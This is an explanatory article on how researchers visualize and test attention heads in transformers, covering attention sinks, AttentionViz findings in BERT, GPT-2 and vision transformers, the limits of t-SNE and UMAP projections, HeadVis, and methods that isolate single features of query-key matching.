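A head needs somewhere to put unneeded attention because the softmax forces each token's weights to sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that if the first token's value vector is close to zero, a head that gives that token a share *a* of its attention passes on its usual mix of the other tokens, multiplied by 1 − *a*. If the share is 90 percent, the output shrinks to a tenth of its usual size. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary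 in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax transformers need such a sink for certain tasks where a head should act only when a trigger appears.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention to the first token helps the model as a whole by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. Each layer mixes this information, and too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors alike. In Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. It spread much further without the special token that opens the text. Removing a token that the model normally relies on may disrupt it in other ways too, so this experiment alone doesn't prove the theory. But the theory also predicts stronger attention to the first token in larger models and after training on longer texts, and they found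 both. In Llama 3.1 405B, 80 percent of heads give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention on average.

*BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that the first token carries structured, global information that shapes the model's output, rather than only absorbing attention. Attention to the first token has also proved hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gave its model a separate learned sink, but the first token still attracted substantial attention in several heads, and the final design omits the added sink.

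In many GPT-2 heads, the first token of each sentence receives most of the attention. This is easy to miss in the scatterplots because, in a sample of 200 sentences, first tokens supply only 200 of about 5,000 keys. The pattern formed by the remaining points may therefore reflect only a small part of what such a head does.

### Colour, brightness and texture in vision transformers

Yeh and colleagues tested ViT-32 with synthetic images. They used smooth gradients running in all directions to look for heads specialized in colour or brightness. In the PCA plots, one head (L0 H10) lined up black-and-white patches by brightness, and another (L1 H11) lined up colourful patches by hue. Patches of similar shade clustered together regardless of their position in the image. The team also used wave patterns of different widths and orientations, and found another head that sorts patches by spatial frequency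 along one axis of the plot and by angle along the other.

The order of the points is weak evidence here. In the first layer, queries and keys depend fairly directly on pixel values, and patches in the grey images differed in little besides position and brightness. PCA finds the main direction of variation, so it might sort such patches by brightness in many heads. The attention weights are better evidence. In Image View, patches attended most to others of the same brightness or colour, and patches in images of concentric circles attended to others with similar curvature. This shows what these heads do with gradients and waves. In photographs, where colour, texture and objects vary together, they may also respond to something else.

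### From neighbouring patches to whole rows

Colouring the patches by row and column revealed heads that work by position. Four heads in layers 1 and 2 of ViT-32 link each patch to its nearest neighbour on the left, right, above or below. In layers 3 and 4, patches attend to their entire row or column. The original ViT paper had already reported that attention reaches further in deeper layers. AttentionViz also showed the shape of this wider attention, which Yeh and colleagues compare to a long, narrow filter, unlike the square filters of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

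*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measures how much position and content each contribute to query-key scores. It uses 5,000 ImageNet images to test two models, DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and a standard ViT with 16-pixel patches. Much as Song and Zhong did for text, it separates each patch's vector into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content. Some heads specialize in matching position with position, and others in matching content with content or content with position, but matching content with content contributes most overall. Position is easiest to read from the patch vectors in early layers, which fits where Yeh and colleagues found their positional heads.

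### A head that attends only to itself

Several early heads of ViT-32 have very diffuse plots. In layer 0, head 8, the points are scattered, but each patch's query sits right beside its own key, and Image View shows every patch attending only to itself. Heads like this form clusters in BERT because the same words recur across sentences. Patches from photographs rarely repeat exactly, which may be why these query-key pairs don't cluster.

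Yeh and colleagues then compared the head's query and key weights and found a correlation of 0.94, which explains much of the behaviour. If the two matrices were identical, a patch's score with itself would be the squared length of its query, and only a patch with a longer vector could score higher. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained small language models in which the two matrices started out as exact copies. Their cosine similarity fell from 1 to about 0.45 during training, and matrices that started out independent ended at 0.19. The correlation of 0.94 looks exceptionally high beside these figures, although the models are very different.

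A low correlation would have been much weaker evidence, because many pairs of weight matrices can produce the same attention pattern. Another head could behave the same way without any visible resemblance between its weights. L0 H8 moves no information between patches, but it can still change each patch's vector through the values.

### Similar and dissimilar patches

Apart from the positional heads, the ViT heads described so far link similar patches. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) show in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* that this is typical mainly of early layers. They studied 16 vision transformers using 2,001 images, each containing a group of similar objects and one that differs. For a patch on an object, they measured how much attention went to objects of the same kind, objects of the other kind and the background. In most models, attention to the same kind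 dominated in early layers, and attention to other objects and the background grew in later ones.

They confirmed the trend from the weights alone. They used singular value decomposition to split W_QᵀW_K into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Tokens along the first direction attend to tokens along the second, so if the two directions coincide, similar tokens attend to each other. The directions were closely aligned in early layers and much less so in deeper ones, with an average cosine near zero in the middle of some models. In some models, however, including several trained without labels, attention to similar patches rises again in the last few layers. One of these, SimMIM, learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and the rise disappeared after further training on classification.

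*Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also finds a division between objects and background, this time among heads. Some heads focus on objects and others on the background when every patch can attend to every other, but the heads look much more alike when patches can attend only within separate windows.

AttentionViz could in principle also show attention between dissimilar patches. For example, the query of a zebra patch would lie near the keys of grass patches rather than those of other zebra patches. But the images that revealed heads for hue and texture were gradients and wave patterns, which contain no objects or backgrounds, so they could not have shown attention between an object and its background.

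## How far the pictures can be trusted, and what they are good for

Three conclusions someone might draw from a clumped plot, such as the one for BERT's L2 H0, each need different evidence: that the head's queries and keys fall into groups, that its tokens attend to the next token, and that BERT needs this head to process text.

The vectors have 64 dimensions, so the best evidence that they form groups is the distances between them before projection. Groups that persist under several projection methods and settings are weaker evidence. To show that tokens attend to the next token, a researcher needs attention weights from many sentences, preferably including sentences other than those that suggested the idea. To show that BERT relies on the head, a researcher has to disable it and check whether BERT's predictions get worse. A head can have a very regular pattern and still matter little, because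 other heads may do the same job. Yeh and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most of a transformer's heads can be removed without much loss of performance.

### What researchers thought of the tool

Before designing AttentionViz, the team interviewed four PhD students and a professor about their work with transformers. Once they had a prototype, they consulted two of these people again, along with an interpretability researcher and a PhD student in vision science. They gave each person a short demonstration, presented some of their own findings and asked for comments.

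These interviews are useful as design feedback but provide little evidence of how well the tool works. Yeh and colleagues report no set tasks and no comparison with another tool, and the four interviewees had already heard the team's findings. The best evidence is that two of them noticed GPT-2's attention to the first token on their own.

Several of the four considered the overview of all heads the most novel and valuable part. One said that "for smaller visualizations, I can just code up something myself", but that this is much harder with more data. The same person wanted a quicker way to label heads. Another worried that so many heads and features might overwhelm users.

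The most natural use interviewees proposed for the plots is forming hypotheses that experiments can then test. After seeing the spirals, for example, they suggested changing or removing BERT's position information to see how much of the shape would remain. In *Visualizing Attention*, Cynthia Chen suggests asking whether the queries of nouns attend to the keys of pronouns.

Three of the first five researchers also wanted to compare heads for pruning or editing, since one of two similar heads might be redundant. But heads with matching query-key plots can still pass on different information through their value vectors. Researchers can use the plots to choose which heads to try removing, but they need to remove them to find out whether the model still works well without them.

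Other proposed uses were debugging and watching attention change during training. One researcher complained that training often fails for reasons that are hard to understand. The 2023 version of AttentionViz would be slow for tracking training. It takes about three hours to prepare each text dataset, so 20 snapshots of a model would take about 60 hours of computing.

The researcher who raised the training problem also had the most serious doubt. They liked the spirals but knew that t-SNE and UMAP distort data, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"

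### How t-SNE and UMAP distort the data

Wattenberg and Viégas, who both worked on AttentionViz, had written a guide to this problem with Johnson seven years earlier. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016) ran t-SNE on artificial data with a known structure and compared the plots with that structure.

For each point i, t-SNE converts the distances to all other points into shares that sum to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ_k exp(−|xᵢ − x_k|² / 2σᵢ²)

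The sum runs over all points except i. The algorithm then searches for positions in the plot that produce similar shares under a slightly different formula. t-SNE sets the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, which is typically between 5 and 50. Widths are therefore small in dense regions and large in sparse ones, which evens out the density of the plot.

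As a result, two clusters looked about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other. Distances between clusters were also unreliable. In a test with three clusters of 50 points, where one pair was five times as far apart as another, low perplexities made all three clusters look equally far apart. A perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement correctly, but no tested value did when each cluster had 200 points.

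Even random data can produce clumps. A plot of 500 random points in 100 dimensions seemed to show dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2. The clumps in BERT's L2 H0 are more convincing because their colours match positions in the sentence, which random clumps would not do.

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* recommends comparing plots with different perplexities. AttentionViz users can switch between t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, but they can't vary the perplexity because the plots are computed in advance. One interviewee praised the overview because it "frees you from tuning hyperparameters", but this convenience also removes a useful check.

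Choosing better settings does not fully solve the problem. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that a t-SNE plot cannot reveal how strongly the original data cluster. The main reason is the same cancellation that makes key translation harmless. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies all the exponentials for point i by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels out of the shares.

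t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot from data with strong clusters and data with much weaker ones. Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 100 between them, so that points in different clusters are ten times as far apart as points in the same cluster. After adding 10,000 to every squared distance, they are only half a percent farther apart, but the plot can stay the same. Bergam and colleagues also showed this with measurements of 2,638 cells, by constructing a second dataset with much weaker clusters and a nearly indistinguishable plot. Each point's neighbours were in the same order, from nearest to farthest, in both datasets.

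This distortion is less serious for conclusions about attention than about clusters. One way to add the constant is to give each point its own extra coordinate, which has the same size for each point and is zero for all the others. These coordinates add nothing to the dot product of two different points, so the attention weights would not change.

The size of the vectors is a bigger problem. If a query in a 25-token sentence scores 5 with one key and 0 with the others, that key gets 86 percent of its attention. Shrinking all queries and keys to a tenth of their length divides the scores by 100, and the share drops to 4.2 percent, barely more than an even split. The t-SNE plot would stay the same because only relative distances affect it. A tight clump can therefore represent either strongly focused attention or attention spread almost evenly.

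UMAP starts from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, and it has similar weaknesses. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) compared earlier evaluations of projection methods in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* and concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are good for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, while PCA is better for comparing distances, densities or the separation of classes. But the evidence on outliers is mixed. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside clusters.

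Jeon and colleagues also reviewed 136 papers that used projections for visual analysis. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for tasks that these methods handle poorly. The same pattern held among papers published after the 2016 guide.

AttentionViz's t-SNE and UMAP plots are reasonable for finding the keys near a query, but not for judging how far apart two clouds of points are or which of two heads has tighter clusters. PCA is better for those comparisons, but it shows only two or three of the 64 dimensions, so points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the others.

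### Checking plots against attention weights

Because projections may distort the data, Yeh and colleagues suggested connecting what users see to interventions, perhaps by adding hypothesis testing to the tool. They themselves checked patterns in Sentence View or Image View, which avoid this distortion by showing the actual attention weights. But an individual example can confirm only what the attention head does in that example, and the average over all sentences can hide exceptions.

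AttentionViz also doesn't show value vectors, a limit the team acknowledged. Suppose a head gives one token 60 percent of its attention and another 10 percent, but their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The first token then adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output, and the second adds one of length 0.5. Someone who sees only the attention weights would wrongly conclude that the first token matters more.

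### HeadVis and newer models

Anthropic's HeadVis (Luger et al.) applies the idea to newer models and includes this missing information. Unlike AttentionViz, it selects the token pairs for which each head produces the largest outputs, then runs PCA separately on the queries, the keys and the outputs. The output for a pair is the information the head takes from the attended token, multiplied by the attention weight. The released code can also plot the value vectors themselves.

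The HeadVis team tested the tool on Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model. They found that one of its heads, already known for helping to measure the width of a line of text, has three behaviours. It links the two parts of a year (such as "1" and "776"), the parts of a long word (such as "interpret" and "ability"), and successive line breaks. The PCA plots of queries, keys and outputs all separated the three behaviours into clusters. The team had coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens, independently of the PCA, so the match between colours and clusters is good evidence that the clusters are real.

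Even here, the plots did not reveal the exact rule. The researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, and the head attended strongly only when the year was from 1000 to 1986. They had not noticed this limit in the attention patterns or when analyzing individual examples.

The plots showed a single cloud for a head that helps choose answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers broke its queries and keys down into features, learned directions that each represent a recognizable concept. The features varied between multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, but the head always seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. The researchers' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples.

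Luger and colleagues treat PCA as "a hypothesis-generation tool rather than a test". Clusters may differ only in directions that have no effect on attention, and the plot may leave out directions that contain real differences.

Another head shows that closeness in these spaces is not the same as similarity of meaning. The team generated 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the four cities in that country.

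This is because the head reversed the relationship between countries and their own cities. Before the head applied its query and key matrices, the mean cosine between a country and its own cities was 0.17. Afterward, with the average query and average key subtracted, Luger and colleagues found that a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In a joint plot, the query for "France" would tend to lie farther from the key for "Paris" than from the key for "Tokyo".

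Labelling points with their tokens can also mislead. In one text, 87 percent of the same head's attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" went to the word "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had added information about Zambia to that word's vector. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the share fell to 8 percent. AttentionViz would label the key "a", which leaves out the information about Zambia.

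HeadVis was soon available for many more models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced that it covered 37 models and more than 36,000 heads on Neuronpedia, a public website for studying the internals of language models. Each model has nearly 1,000 heads on average, too many to compare easily in a grid of scatterplots, so Neuronpedia instead ranks heads by measures such as an induction score.

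Such rankings are quick, but they show only behaviours that someone has thought to measure. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", so it treats a rhyme as a kind of repetition. The induction score misses this because it counts only literal repetition. An overview of plots could still help reveal behaviours that nobody has yet defined.

### Isolating one feature of the match

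A joint plot shows everything in the queries and keys at once. Lee and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, instead isolate how much one chosen feature contributes to the match between queries and keys. They cite AttentionViz as earlier work but use their own method and code.

They compare pairs that match on the feature with pairs that don't, keeping everything else the same. Suppose each query and key has one entry for colour and one for shape, each either 1 or −1, and all combinations are equally common. Each query has one key that matches it in both and another that matches only in shape. Multiplying the entries and averaging over many pairs gives:

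| Entries multiplied | Colour matches | Colour differs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query colour × key colour | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Query shape × key shape | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour × shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the difference removes shape and leaves only colour. In a real head, a feature is usually spread across a combination of entries, so Lee and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to the table of differences. This gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys, and how many there are.

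The researchers first tested the method on a small model with a single attention head. The head had to find, among 16 items, the one whose two hidden properties matched a given pair. When the vectors had enough entries for both properties, the method recovered the correct number of directions. The researchers then swapped the parts of two keys that carried the properties, and all the attention moved from the correct item to the other one. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. With too few entries, the head stored the two properties in overlapping directions (called superposition), and the method could no longer recover their dimensions correctly.

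Next they studied two open-weight language models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, corresponded to a single direction. Swapping two keys' components along these five directions moved attention from one category to another far more effectively than swapping their components along five random directions. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use other features.

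Another experiment used texts that describe nine objects in labelled boxes and end with a question, such as which box holds the jam. A head can find the answer by the object's place in the order or by the word "jam". Lee and colleagues found that order usually took up two or three directions and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Changing either component moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

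Because dot products are additive, each attention score can also be split exactly into parts due to order and identity, plus an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part of the head's score favoured the wrong box, a mistake that the final attention weights might have hidden.

For the same heads, an ordinary PCA plot of the complete queries and keys revealed order in the first few directions but missed where the object's identity was stored. After the researchers isolated identity, UMAP made its clusters easier to see, while PCA better showed how the queries lined up with the keys.

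Unlike AttentionViz, this method requires researchers to know which feature they are looking for. A joint plot could suggest candidates, which researchers could then test by contrasting matched and unmatched pairs. The swaps provide stronger evidence of why a head attends where it does than a plot would. But Lee and colleagues measured where the attention went, not whether the model then named a different box, so the experiments don't show how much the model's answers depend on these heads.
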